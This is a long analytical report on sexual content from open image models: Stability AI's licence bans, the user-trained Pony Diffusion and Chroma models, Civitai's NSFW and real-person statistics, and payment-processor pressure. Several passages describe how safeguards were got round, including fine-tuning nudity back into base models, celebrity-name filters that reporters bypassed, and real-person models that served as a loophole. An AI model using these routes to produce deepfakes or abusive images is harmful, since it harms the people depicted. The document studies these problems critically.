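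The ban applies to people who run the models on their own computers under Stability AI's research, community or enterprise licence, which the company introduced for its later models. Someone who now makes explicit pictures at home with Stable Diffusion 3.5 is therefore breaking the rules, in the company's view. A court might have to decide whether terms from 2025 bind a person who downloaded the model in 2024.

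Recipients of Stable Diffusion 1 hold an irrevocable licence with its own list of forbidden uses, so a later policy from one of the model's several makers cannot easily take away their rights. Stability AI did not publish version 1.5. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai told users it had concluded that Stability AI's new ban did not affect 1.5, XL or models derived from XL.

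Even where the ban is binding, Stability AI has little power over private users because it cannot see their pictures. Its stated penalty is suspending or ending access to its products and services, which someone with a working copy of the model no longer needs. Victims and prosecutors can already act against NCII and CSAM under the law, so the policy mainly adds a ban on lawful explicit material, which nobody else has a reason to enforce.

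Businesses have more to lose, and Civitai complied at once. It removed the affected models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, from its website's image generator. It also took down all pictures made with those models that it rated R or above, and barred users from posting new ones. This affected fewer than 6,000 pictures, and their uploaders had seven days to save them. The generator also stopped supporting 563 add-ons and other adapted files, but users could still download them.

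Civitai said that people had made "very limited use" of those 563 files. Kamachee and colleagues counted about 56,000 NSFW models based on version 1 and XL, roughly a hundred times as many. But the ban also covered Stable Video Diffusion, which makes short video clips and was more popular for sexual content elsewhere. In the autumn of 2025, a few months after the ban took effect, Kamachee and colleagues searched three sexual forums on Reddit for the names of ten open video models. Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% of the results, more than any other model.

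## Unstable Diffusion, Pony Diffusion and Chroma: models trained by their users

A company's decision to leave nudity out of a model matters less if users can train a large model themselves. An add-on needs only a small set of pictures, but a fine-tune on millions of pictures also needs captions, rented graphics processors and funding. After 2022, several groups outside the big companies tried to fund such training, and some published models that could generate images of explicit sex.

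### Anime models and the NovelAI leak

Many of the first popular fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion were for anime. Volunteers trained one of them, Waifu Diffusion, in 2022 on pictures from an image board whose members label every drawing in great detail. The labels gave hobbyists free captions for a huge number of drawings, but they also reflected the members' interests. Wagner and Cetinic found many sexually explicit terms in the vocabulary and comparatively few for nature or art history. Among some 11,000 popular Civitai items whose captioning software they could identify, more than 70% had captions in this style. People also used the software that produces these captions on photographs, so a model could acquire a sexual vocabulary simply because its maker had picked the usual tool.

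NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories, trained its own anime version of Stable Diffusion and launched it in October 2022. The company meant to keep the model on its servers, but within days an intruder stole the files and they spread online. Hobbyists averaged the leaked weights with those of other models, a technique called merging, so parts of NovelAI's work ended up in many free anime models. A company had therefore paid for some of the training behind these user-made models. Their popularity is also weak evidence of demand for sexual imagery in particular, because NovelAI's model could draw nudity but also drew anime far better than plain Stable Diffusion did.

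### Unstable Diffusion

Unstable Diffusion was a Discord community that made AI pornography. One of its administrators called the server an "ethical" space, according to GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*. In December 2022, weeks after the protest against Stable Diffusion 2.0, the group asked the public on Kickstarter to fund a model of its own. The group complained in its appeal that the last company to release an open model had given in to investors and published a "heavily neutered version" of its previous one.

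The group said that $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million pictures, split about equally among anime and cosplay, artworks, and photographs. It also planned to exclude all children from the training data so that nobody could use its service to make abusive images of them. CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art* reports that the campaign raised $56,177 from 867 backers, or about $65 each. It is hard to know how many of them wanted pornography, because the group wrote in its appeal about artistic freedom and better human anatomy. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* remarks on how carefully the group avoided stating its intentions.

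Kickstarter suspended the campaign around December 21 and cancelled the pledges. Its notice to backers, which one of them posted in darjr's *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, gave only general grounds for suspending projects. In its public statement, *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, the company asked whether AI projects copy artists' work without consent and whether they put anyone at risk of harm. The statement did not mention pornography. Copyright and artists' livelihoods probably had at least as much to do with the suspension as sex did. Unstable Diffusion blamed "a loud subset of artists" and invited supporters to pay through its own website. The group could still reach its backers, but unlike Pony Diffusion, its planned model never became a common base for other people's work.

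### Pony Diffusion and Chroma

A developer known as AstraliteHeart, who founded the small company PurpleSmartAI, created Pony Diffusion. The first version generated characters from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. AstraliteHeart made it by further training an early version of Waifu Diffusion on about 80,000 pictures, according to PromptLayer's *pony-diffusion*, to supply portraits for a platform where people could talk to invented characters. By version 6, the training set had grown to 2.6 million pictures and also included anime, other cartoons and "furry" art, which depicts animals with human traits.

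Lodestone Rock developed Chroma from FLUX.1-schnell, a version of Flux whose licence allows almost any use. The model card for *Chroma*, published during training, promised a "fully uncensored" model that would restore "missing anatomical concepts". PurpleSmartAI was one of the project's sponsors.

The developers' own descriptions, chiefly *Pony Diffusion V6*, the card for *Pony V7* and the Chroma card, give these details:

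| | Pony V6 | Pony V7 | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Around the start of 2024 | October 2025 | 2025 |
| Base model | Stable Diffusion XL | AuraFlow | FLUX.1-schnell |
| Training pictures | 2.6 million, from 10 million | About 10 million, from over 30 million | 5 million, from 20 million |
| Sexual content | Equal parts safe, questionable and explicit | Equal parts safe, questionable and explicit | "Fully uncensored" |
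| Stated exclusions | Artists' names; work covered by an opt-out; explicit pictures of underage characters | Artists' names; work covered by an opt-out; "inappropriate explicit content" | None in the training summary |
| Licence | No paid services without permission | No paid services or larger companies without permission | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Main support | Subscribers to a Discord server | A character app, subscribers and donated computing | Donations and sponsors |

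These figures are rough, and some conflict. The company's web page for *Pony V7* gives 8.5 million training pictures instead of 10 million. The V7 card describes equal amounts of pony, furry, cartoon and anime art, but a 2024 plan, *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, called for 10% each of pony and furry art and 25% each of anime and realistic pictures. AstraliteHeart wrote in the same plan that over half of V6's training pictures were safe for work, but by the published ratio only a third were "safe". Both can be true if some of the "questionable" pictures count as safe for work.

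Version 6 excluded explicit pictures of underage characters, a narrower rule than Unstable Diffusion's plan to leave out children altogether. If a model can combine ordinary pictures of children with sexual pictures of adults, as Emad Mostaque had argued, keeping abusive drawings out of the training set does not remove the risk that it will generate sexual images of children. AstraliteHeart asked Stability AI's staff about better protection against CSAM in adapted models but got no answer, according to *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!*. PurpleSmartAI promised to publish safety classifiers after V7. It used both people and software to moderate its own image service, but that moderation does not cover people who run Pony on their own computers.

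The published details of V6 mention no safeguard against depicting real people. That matters less for a model that mostly draws cartoons, though users can add a real person's face to almost any base model with a LoRA. V7 and Chroma learned from photographs too. The training summary for *Chroma1 Base*, one of the finished models, lists artistic, photographic and niche styles but no excluded subjects.

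### How a fork becomes a standard

Pony V6 began as a fork of XL, meaning a copy that other people develop in their own direction. It became a separate base model because add-ons do not transfer well between models that differ too much.

An add-on trained on XL contains a correction to XL's weights. Pony's training changed those weights, so applying the same correction to Pony produces a combination that nobody trained. The add-on may still work if the weights have changed only a little, but training on millions of pictures had changed Pony a great deal. People who wanted reliable add-ons for Pony therefore had to train new ones, and each new add-on gave other users a reason to choose Pony over XL.

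By June 2024, according to AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!*, V6 had become "a well-recognized base model despite its finetune origins", and Pony and its derivatives had overtaken base XL models on Civitai in both downloads and pictures made on the site. By that November V6 had been downloaded 468,000 times and used to make 160 million pictures, according to figures from a Civitai livestream, and most of the roughly 3,500 LoRAs that users trained on the site each day were for Pony. Wagner and Cetinic found Pony among the ten most downloaded checkpoints in January 2025. Although Pony is a derivative of Stable Diffusion, they listed it separately from the other derivatives.

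AstraliteHeart had not planned this and dislikes LoRAs, writing in *Long path to V7 and beyond*, a post about V7, that they are useful but have "always felt like a hack". Pony's standing also depended heavily on one platform. By contrast, the Hugging Face listing for *pony diffusion v6* shows only 48 add-ons and 47 fine-tunes, and the site does not track the model's downloads.

Download rankings are a poor measure of popularity. They favour older models and leave out people who use a model on Civitai's own generator without downloading it. More importantly, they don't show what people made with a model or why they preferred it.

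### Why people chose Pony

Pony V6's licence was stricter than XL's, so a freer licence can't explain why users moved to V6. XL's licence allowed businesses to charge for making pictures, while V6's barred paid services from running the model or its derivatives without permission. People making pictures at home had little reason to care about either rule.

Anime and cartoon style is a much better explanation for Pony's popularity. "Anime" appears as a tag on about 30% of the models that Wagner and Cetinic examined, and Pony recognized many obscure characters that a general model would miss. It also followed written instructions well, which AstraliteHeart attributed to detailed captions on about half of the training pictures. Someone who wanted two particular cartoon characters in a specific, nonsexual scene would still have had good reason to choose Pony.

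Most pictures that users posted were not innocent, though. *Let's Talk Numbers*, a Civitai user's count, estimated that people posted about 50,000 Pony V6 pictures a day and found that few had either of the two mildest of the site's five ratings. But most pictures on Civitai in 2024 were rated above the mildest level, whichever model produced them, so showing that Pony attracted sexual use in particular would require comparing its ratings with those of other anime models. Posted pictures may also be a small part of the total. The 160 million pictures from the livestream work out at roughly half a million a day over ten months, about ten times the estimated number posted.

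The developer removed artists' names from the captions, so the model did not readily produce particular artists' styles, which many users wanted. Stable Diffusion 2 had a similar gap with nudity, but this time users stayed and made LoRAs for the missing styles, some of them extremely popular. This fits the idea that people want control over a model whatever the restriction concerns. It also shows that people will repair a gap in a model they otherwise like. Stable Diffusion 2 had little else to offer people who drew characters, and version 1 was still available.

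Pony probably succeeded because it combined good character drawing with sexual content, and neither would have been enough alone. XL could already draw nudity, so Pony was not unique in that. But a model that drew the same characters and could not draw them nude would have lost at least some of Pony's users. Version 7 could help separate the two factors, because its developer describes the same mix of ratings but admits that the model is worse at applying a requested style. A sharp fall in use would suggest that quality mattered more, although AuraFlow also needed more memory than XL, which could have put people off by itself.

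### What the training costs

Training Chroma took about 105,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, equivalent to 12 years on a single one, according to the release note for *Chroma*. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $210,000, more than eight times what Unstable Diffusion had expected to spend on fifteen times as many pictures. The original Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on an older, slower chip, so Chroma was an expensive modification.

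Training takes more computation when there are more pictures, a larger network, or repeated passes through the same pictures. Doubling the height and width of the training pictures makes training about four times as slow, and AstraliteHeart later regretted training V7 at high resolution throughout. Captioning took as much time and computing as training itself. Many captioning programs would not handle explicit pictures or could not identify the characters, so the developer spent a long time comparing alternatives. One appeal for computing power was addressed to companies or a wealthy furry fan.

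The base model's licence seems to have mattered little to Pony's users, but it mattered a great deal to developers with bills like these and helped to decide which models they built on. AstraliteHeart wanted to build V7 on Stable Diffusion 3, but its standard commercial licence allowed only 6,000 pictures a month, and Stability AI did not reply when he asked for a larger one. AuraFlow, a model by a small team of engineers, had the same permissive licence as FLUX.1-schnell. Schnell was also a distilled model, one trained to produce in a few steps what normally takes many, and AstraliteHeart considered such models risky to retrain on a large scale, though Lodestone Rock succeeded in doing so with Schnell.

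Chroma also shows a limit of leaving nudity out of a base model. Retraining may cost far more than most individuals can afford, but only one group has to pay for it. Lodestone Rock offered Chroma as a neutral base for others to fine-tune, and wrote, "We did the heavy lifting so you don't have to." Nobody can say how much of the 105,000 hours went into restoring anatomy. The project also had to make a distilled model trainable and teach it anime and furry art, and it might have attracted sponsors for that work alone.

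### Successors in 2026

Pony lost its near-monopoly on anime add-ons to other forks. The best known is Illustrious, an anime fine-tune of XL that the South Korean company OnomaAI released in 2024. It also became a base for add-ons. AstraliteHeart planned a corrected V7.1, then a V8 that would edit existing pictures, with an Apache 2.0 licence for the new generation. By spring 2026, the Hugging Face page of Chroma's developer listed two newer models, Chroma2-Kaleidoscope and Zeta-Chroma.

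Civitai was still adding models to its generator and its training service in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Older models also remained in use. Cui and colleagues studied AI-made sexual images of real people posted on a 4chan board in early 2026 and attributed more than 42% of them to the Stable Diffusion family, based on a commercial detector's estimate of each image's source.

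## Civitai: measuring what people ask for and share

Civitai, the site where Pony Diffusion became a standard, publicly shows the pictures users post, many of their prompts, the models they upload, and the requests they pay others to fulfil. Five studies published between 2024 and 2026 use these records, and their figures for the share of sexual material range from about 3% to 80%.

### Growth, Buzz and bounties

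Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai in November 2022 as a place to share adapted versions of Stable Diffusion. A year later it had 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had led a $5.1 million investment that valued the company at $20 million. The deal drew criticism, including 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*.

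Few of Civitai's registered users publish anything. By mid-December 2023, about 56,800 people had shared a picture or a model, and about 11,600 of them had uploaded a model, according to *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

Civitai users spend Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand, to make pictures on the site's own generator and to tip one another. In autumn 2023 Civitai added bounties, in which a user describes what they want, usually with example pictures, and offers Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

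In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were requests for a LoRA and 30% for a finished image. Anyone who has the LoRA can keep using it, so one request may lead to many more images than the requester intended.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. In April 2026 it moved its mature content to a second site, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni. All five studies describe the site as it was before these changes.

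### Ratings, tags and titles

Civitai gives each picture one of five ratings:

- PG: safe for work.
- PG-13: revealing clothes, violence or light gore.
- R: adult themes, partial nudity or graphic violence.
- X: graphic nudity.
- XXX: explicit sex or disturbing graphic content.

Amazon's image-recognition software, other classifiers and human reviewers assign the ratings.

Wagner and Cetinic collected the ratings of 40.6 million pictures and counted everything above PG as NSFW. By that measure the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

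*Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) covers 6.5 million pictures from October 2023 to April 2024, when the NSFW share rose from 55% to 73%. The paper defines that share as everything above PG-13, but Wagner and Cetinic's later study describes the same figures as everything above PG. Pictures above PG rose about sixfold, from 224,000 a month to 1.35 million. PG pictures also increased, from about 182,000 a month to 502,000, so the share did not rise because people stopped posting them. Pony V6 came out in the middle of this period and may account for part of the rise. A change in the classifiers could also have contributed.

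De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also examined the wording of 6.1 million prompts. They split each prompt at its commas and grouped the phrases that appeared at least 500 times into about 100 topics. Many topics concerned women's bodies, nudity and sex, while others concerned cameras, lighting and artists' names. This method does not establish the researchers' conclusion that users predominantly prefer explicit content, because a topic can contain many different phrases without appearing in many prompts. The two most frequent phrases were "masterpiece" and "best quality".

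Wei and colleagues measured this more directly by running prompts posted up to December 2023 through an OpenAI text classifier, which flagged 27% as NSFW. The share of sexual images was probably higher, because a model may add nudity that nobody requested. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints for a woman, without further description, most of the images were nudes. The same prompt for a man often produced someone in professional clothes.

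Wei and colleagues also counted tags, which users or Amazon's software attach to pictures and models. At least one NSFW tag appeared on 72% of pictures but only 17% of models. Civitai's own NSFW flag covered 9% of models.

For bounties, Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold at R and found that 43% had at least one example picture with that rating or higher. They then used a language model to identify written requests for adult material among the remaining bounties, which raised the total to 48%. The weekly share passed half by September 2024 and kept rising.

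Hawkins and colleagues used the narrowest measure, whether an add-on's title advertised sexual content. On Civitai, 3.3% of the Stable Diffusion add-ons and 5.3% of the Flux add-ons they examined had such a title. They included only add-ons with at least 250 downloads and the base model's name in the title, so these shares may not hold for the whole site.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Test for NSFW or sexual content | Share |
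|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cetinic | Posted pictures | December 2024 | Rated above PG | 80% |
| Wei and colleagues | Posted pictures | To December 2023 | At least one NSFW tag | 72% |
| De Rosa Palmini and colleagues | Posted pictures | November 2023 | Rated above PG | 58% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Bounties | October 2023 to January 2025 | Example rated R or higher, or adult request in words | 48% |
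| Ghosh and colleagues | Bounties | Same | Example rated R or higher | 43% |
| Wei and colleagues | Prompts | To December 2023 | OpenAI text classifier | 27% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Bounties with pictures | October 2023 to January 2025 | OpenAI classifier flags an example as sexual | 23% |
| Civitai's founder | Posted content | Late 2023 | PG-13 or above, in the company's view | Under 20% |
| Wei and colleagues | Models | To December 2023 | At least one NSFW tag | 17% |
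| Wei and colleagues | Models | To December 2023 | Civitai's own flag | 9% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Flux add-ons | To December 2024 | Sexual title | 5.3% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Stable Diffusion add-ons | To December 2024 | Sexual title | 3.3% |

The number of bounties counted as sexual depends heavily on the test. Nearly twice as many bounties had a picture rated R or higher as had one that OpenAI's classifier flagged as sexual. Some of the difference comes from violent pictures, which can also be rated R. When Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's labels with all of the classifier's warnings, including those for violence, the two agreed on 77% of bounties. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers counted R-rated pictures as safe.

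Counting models gives a lower share of sexual content than counting pictures, because people often make sexual pictures with general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues found that 37% of NSFW pictures came from models without an NSFW label, where users had put the sexual content in the prompt. Counting titles misses even more, since a title has room for only a few words.

The founder's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. Maier was responding to a report that 60% of the site's content was NSFW, based on 50,000 pictures. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes*, Goldman quotes the company's answer that "less than 20% of the posted content" was what it considered PG-13 or above. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found that 58% was above PG at about that time, which is the same threshold, so the definition doesn't explain the gap. The company may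 have applied its ratings more leniently then. It may also have been counting everything users generated, which it put at 3 million pictures a day, whereas they posted only about 18,000 a day that November. Under 20% could be right for that larger total, but the company's statement was about posted content.

### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic instead used the platform's own marker for real people and found 33,804 add-ons representing about 16,000 individuals. Not all of the people depicted were famous. More than 1,000 of the "celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

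Uploads jumped with the arrival of Flux and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. By then, 44% of the new Flux add-ons in Hawkins and colleagues' sample depicted real people. But models of real people made up about 15% of all models on Civitai, roughly the same share as in December 2023, when Wei and colleagues counted 13,516 of them. Their number had more than doubled in that year, but so had the number of other models. Flux seems to have attracted people who make models of real people without increasing these models' share of the site.

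Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 models of real people by gender and found that 96% depicted women, or 27 for every one that depicted a man. Women also outnumber men in Civitai's pictures in general, but only by about six to one in Wagner and Cetinic's sample, so a general preference for drawing women can't explain the whole imbalance. Better image quality can't explain it either.

Of the bounties, 323 (6.7%) asked for a real person, and 289 of those were for women. Civitai had put the share of bounties for real people at 10%, according to DailyAI. Only 24 of the 323 were NSFW by Ghosh and colleagues' test, but requesters had reason to be discreet because the site already prohibited sexual pictures of real people. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife, but nobody on the site could check whether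 this was true or whether she had agreed.

### What gains attention

Models that Civitai flagged as NSFW had an average of 3,843 downloads by December 2023, compared with 1,156 for other models, according to Wei and colleagues. They also had about three times as many favourites. The gap was smaller for pictures, with NSFW pictures averaging 1,030 views and others 867. A few very popular models can greatly raise an average, but NSFW models also had a higher median number of posted pictures made with them, at 22 compared with 14 for other models.

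Models of real people got less attention than other models on every measure. They averaged 582 downloads, compared with 1,539 for the rest, and people posted fewer pictures made with them. This doesn't show that people had little interest in sexual pictures of real people, because Civitai banned such pictures and its records would miss any that were kept elsewhere. A model of one particular person also appeals to fewer users than a model of a pose or a drawing style.

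Wei and colleagues also compared the follower counts of users who had shared at least three NSFW or real-person items with those of everyone else. The median was 1.5 times as high for users who had shared such models and six times as high for those who had shared such pictures. The difference may largely reflect how active people were, because everyone in the first group had posted at least three items, while the comparison group includes people who posted once and left. A fairer comparison would match users by how much they had posted.

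### Small payments and a few busy users

The average payment was $6.00 for an NSFW bounty and $5.30 for any other. This 70-cent difference is small compared with the variation within each group. Payments totaled about $27,300 over more than 15 months. The true total is higher because some requesters arranged further payments in the comments.

Tips were even smaller. By December 2023, models flagged as NSFW had received an average of 70 Buzz each, or seven cents, and other models about half as much. All the "celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips when Hawkins and colleagues counted. One user had uploaded 975 of them, which would have earned about $42 at the average rate. Some uploaders also link to Patreon and similar services where supporters can pay them, and the studies don't measure that income. Even so, payments on Civitai itself were too small to explain why someone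 would make hundreds of models.

Ghosh and colleagues measured how unevenly users posted bounties with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if everyone posts the same number and approaches 1 if one person in a large group posts them all. The formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of users and xᵢ is the number of bounties that user i posted. Suppose five users post 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 bounties, so that one user posts half of the total of 10. Three pairs of users differ by 1, three by 4 and one by 3, which adds up to 18. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 36. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, so G is 0.36.

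The real figures for NSFW bounties are almost the same as in this example. The Gini coefficient was 0.37, and the busiest fifth of requesters made 49% of requests. The coefficient was 0.41 for other bounties and 0.45 for requests for real people. Demand for sexual material was therefore spread slightly more evenly across users than demand for other material, rather than coming from a small group. The supply of "celebrity" models was much more uneven. Only 2,804 people uploaded any, and half of them uploaded just one.

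### Paid work on Fiverr

Some people earn real money from sexual AI images on other sites. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman studied Fiverr, a general freelancing site that prohibits sexual services. In November 2025, they found 810 candidate listings using 21 search phrases, Fiverr's public page lists and links between listings. A language model classified 593 of these as offering sexual content made with AI. Such listings also made up 3.1% of a sample of 1,028 from ordinary categories such as AI art and logo design.

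Basic prices for the sexual listings were similar to those for other AI work, which had medians between $10 and $25. Dawoud and colleagues estimated each seller's revenue by multiplying the basic price by the number of reviews and waiting orders. Fewer than half of the sexual listings had made a sale. Among those that had, the median revenue was $60 and the highest was $33,660. The top tenth of sellers earned 61% of the total revenue. The Gini coefficient for sellers' income was 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 in the ordinary categories. It isn't directly comparable with the figures for Civitai's bounties, which measure buyers' requests.

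Three-quarters of the sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% in the ordinary AI categories. The researchers suggest that some of them may have moved there because MrDeepFakes closed that May. But Fiverr prohibits these listings. If it regularly removes them, most of those online at any time will be recent, so a single snapshot can't show whether the trade is growing or just has high turnover.

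The study also judged that 83% of the sexual listings offered features, such as face swaps, that could be used to make deepfakes. Twenty-two percent explicitly offered to train a custom model or work from a customer's photographs, but the listings don't show whose photographs customers sent. More than half mentioned OnlyFans, the subscription site for adult content, so many buyers may have wanted pictures of an invented person to sell there.

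Sellers' choice of tools offers some evidence about why people use open models. Sexual listings named Stable Diffusion about as often as listings for general AI art did (24% and 21%). But only 4% of the sexual listings named Midjourney, a closed service that prohibits sexual content, compared with 47% of the general ones. The prohibition is the obvious reason for this gap, though sellers who broke Midjourney's rules would also have avoided naming it.

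### Revealing demand or amplifying it

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai amplifies demand for sexual material. The site ranked makers of "celebrity" models on a leaderboard, which rewarded them with status. Uploaders also add popular tags such as "sexy" to help others find their models, which makes those tags more common. The argument is plausible, but Civitai does not disclose how tags affect what users see, so the size of any effect is unknown.

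Wei and colleagues found that models with more downloads and favourites also had more pictures posted from them, and they suggest that limiting attention to models could reduce the making of abusive images. But the link is modest. For NSFW models, the correlation between downloads and pictures was 0.29, so one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, since a model that makes good pictures will attract downloads.

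Some people may also come to Civitai because other services prohibit sexual pictures, which would raise the share of sexual content on the site even if nobody's tastes changed. Wei and colleagues found that prompts on Civitai were more sexual overall than those in large collections from Midjourney and from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. Because Civitai may attract these users, 80% is not an estimate of how much of all AI image-making is sexual, or even of how people use open models at home.

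Maier told Goldman he was "not a huge fan of pornography", but he defended allowing it because, he said, the people who make it improve the models for everyone. He said that what a model learns about one part of the body affects how it draws others, so a model that draws genitals badly will also draw odd fingers. Stable Diffusion 2's trouble drawing people fits the general idea, but its training had also left out many ordinary pictures of people, and Maier gave no measurements.

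A change in what users gain or pay would test amplification better than any of these correlations. Civitai made such a change in October 2025, when it announced that users would no longer be able to spend "Blue Buzz", one of its currencies, on generating NSFW pictures on the site and would need "Yellow Buzz" instead (Civitai, 2025). If the site's incentives had been creating much of the demand, the NSFW share of generated pictures should have fallen soon afterwards. Publicly posted pictures could give only a rough answer, because people can also make pictures at home and upload them.

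## Civitai's bans: card companies, platform rules and re-uploaded models

Civitai stopped users from spending Blue Buzz on NSFW pictures partly to satisfy the companies that process card payments. It had tightened its rules several times since 2023, usually after journalists exposed abuse or a company it relied on threatened to leave.

### OctoML and the first blocks

In 2023 Civitai sent its users' prompts to a supplier, OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. On December 5, 404 Media published an investigation that drew on leaked internal OctoML messages, according to which some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography." Reporters also saw prompts asking for sexual images of real people.

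Civitai added two safeguards that same day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. One blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. It worked for two of the most famous singers, but reporters could still get sexual pictures of other celebrities. The other was a small file that the generator applied whenever it detected a mature theme in a prompt, to steer the model away from drawing children. By that evening Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million pictures. Some users had noticed the file the night before, so the count may cover more than a day. But Civitai said it produced about 3 million pictures a day in total, so mature prompts probably accounted for a substantial share.

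OctoML then added its own, much stricter filter, which blocked nudity in general. Civitai told users to complain to OctoML and began looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way, just as we do." OctoML ended the contract, citing its commitment to safe and responsible AI. By Saturday morning Civitai had found a possible replacement and told users that NSFW generation might return the next day.

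OctoML could impose its filter overnight because every picture passed through its service. But Civitai could choose other suppliers, and people who had downloaded models could keep generating images on their own computers.

### Promises about children and a ban on bounties

In 2024 Civitai joined Safety by Design, a set of commitments organised by Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. Civitai promised to assess whether its own models could generate CSAM and to give users ways to report abuse. The results included about 400 blocked uploads and five to ten removals a month. Blocking an upload is more effective than removing it later, because nobody has downloaded the file yet. But these figures count only what Civitai caught, so they can't show how much it missed. The commitments concerned children, so models of adult celebrities were subject only to Civitai's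 other rules.

In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people. The ban ended these open commissions on the site but could do little to reduce the supply of models, because Civitai had about a hundred "celebrity" models for every such bounty.

Civitai had also been putting a notice on bounties that it recognised as requests for a real person. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the SFW ("safe for work") requests for real people (256 of 299), but on only 58.3% of the NSFW ones (14 of 24). The second figure is imprecise because there were so few NSFW requests (95% confidence interval about 39% to 76%), but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

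So Civitai missed more of the requests that could do the most harm, perhaps because those requesters were more discreet. The true gap could be even wider. The researchers used a language model to find requests for real people, but it would not process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties with NSFW examples. It would have missed any of these bounties that identified the target only in a picture.

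### The card companies' ultimatum

Civitai said in a later post that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments. The company stressed that the processors had not asked for better moderation or for less NSFW content.

Civitai first made narrower concessions. In spring 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, several fetishes and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

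These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they had three days left to pay by card, but the processor left a day early. When some users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the new rules, it replied that specialist processors would not begin talks unless the rules were in place.

On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, famous or private, whatever its rating. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. The company said potential payment partners required the change. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the deepfake provisions in the European Union's AI Act.

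The payment talks explain the timing and breadth of the ban better than the new laws do. Civitai told users that it had to finish the removals that week to prepare for the new partners' service. The TAKE IT DOWN Act concerns intimate images, so it gave Civitai no obvious reason to delete content showing Harrison Ford fully clothed. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because new laws may have made the processors more cautious.

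The ban did not bring card payments back to the main site. Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The drop may overstate the loss of customers. Before the cut-off, Civitai had urged users to stock up on Buzz and take out annual memberships, so some did not need to buy more by September.

Civitai banned models of real people within days of losing its payment processor, but continued to allow lawful sexual content for months while its number of paying customers fell. The company presented this as a defence of creative freedom. It also made commercial sense, since NSFW models drew far more downloads than other models, and models of real people drew fewer.

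### One site becomes two

In August 2025 the company launched Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out NSFW content. In October it turned Green into a separate platform with its own currency and card payments. The original site kept its sexual content and still could not take cards. Civitai called the original "our freedom-first platform" and promised that this would not change.

About six months later, in April 2026, Civitai made its original address the SFW site and moved mature content to a second one, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says the second site accepts only cryptocurrency. Civitai's release notes, collected by Releasebot, also mention the second site.

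The processors had demanded the removal of all NSFW content, but it was removed only from the well-known address. People who want it must now find another site and, if Sogni is right, use a payment method that many people find awkward. Nobody has published figures on whether they make fewer sexual pictures as a result.

Civitai also wants to build software that would let anyone run a similar site under their own rules, so that no payment processor or government could shut down all the sites. If the plan works, it will weaken card companies' control over lawful pornography. It will also make a ban on models of real people harder to enforce, because each site could decide whether to ban them.

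### What the written rules covered

Before May 2025, Civitai's rules dealt mainly with pictures. Its 2023 policy allowed models of real people but prohibited showing those people in "any mature or suggestive context", and told users to dress them as a conservative high school would require. This left a large loophole, because an uploader could publish a model of an actress with a few modest sample pictures, and anyone could download it and make sexual ones at home. Because Civitai did not permit explicit pictures of identifiable people, Hawkins and colleagues had to look in tags and descriptions for signs that a model was meant for sexual images.

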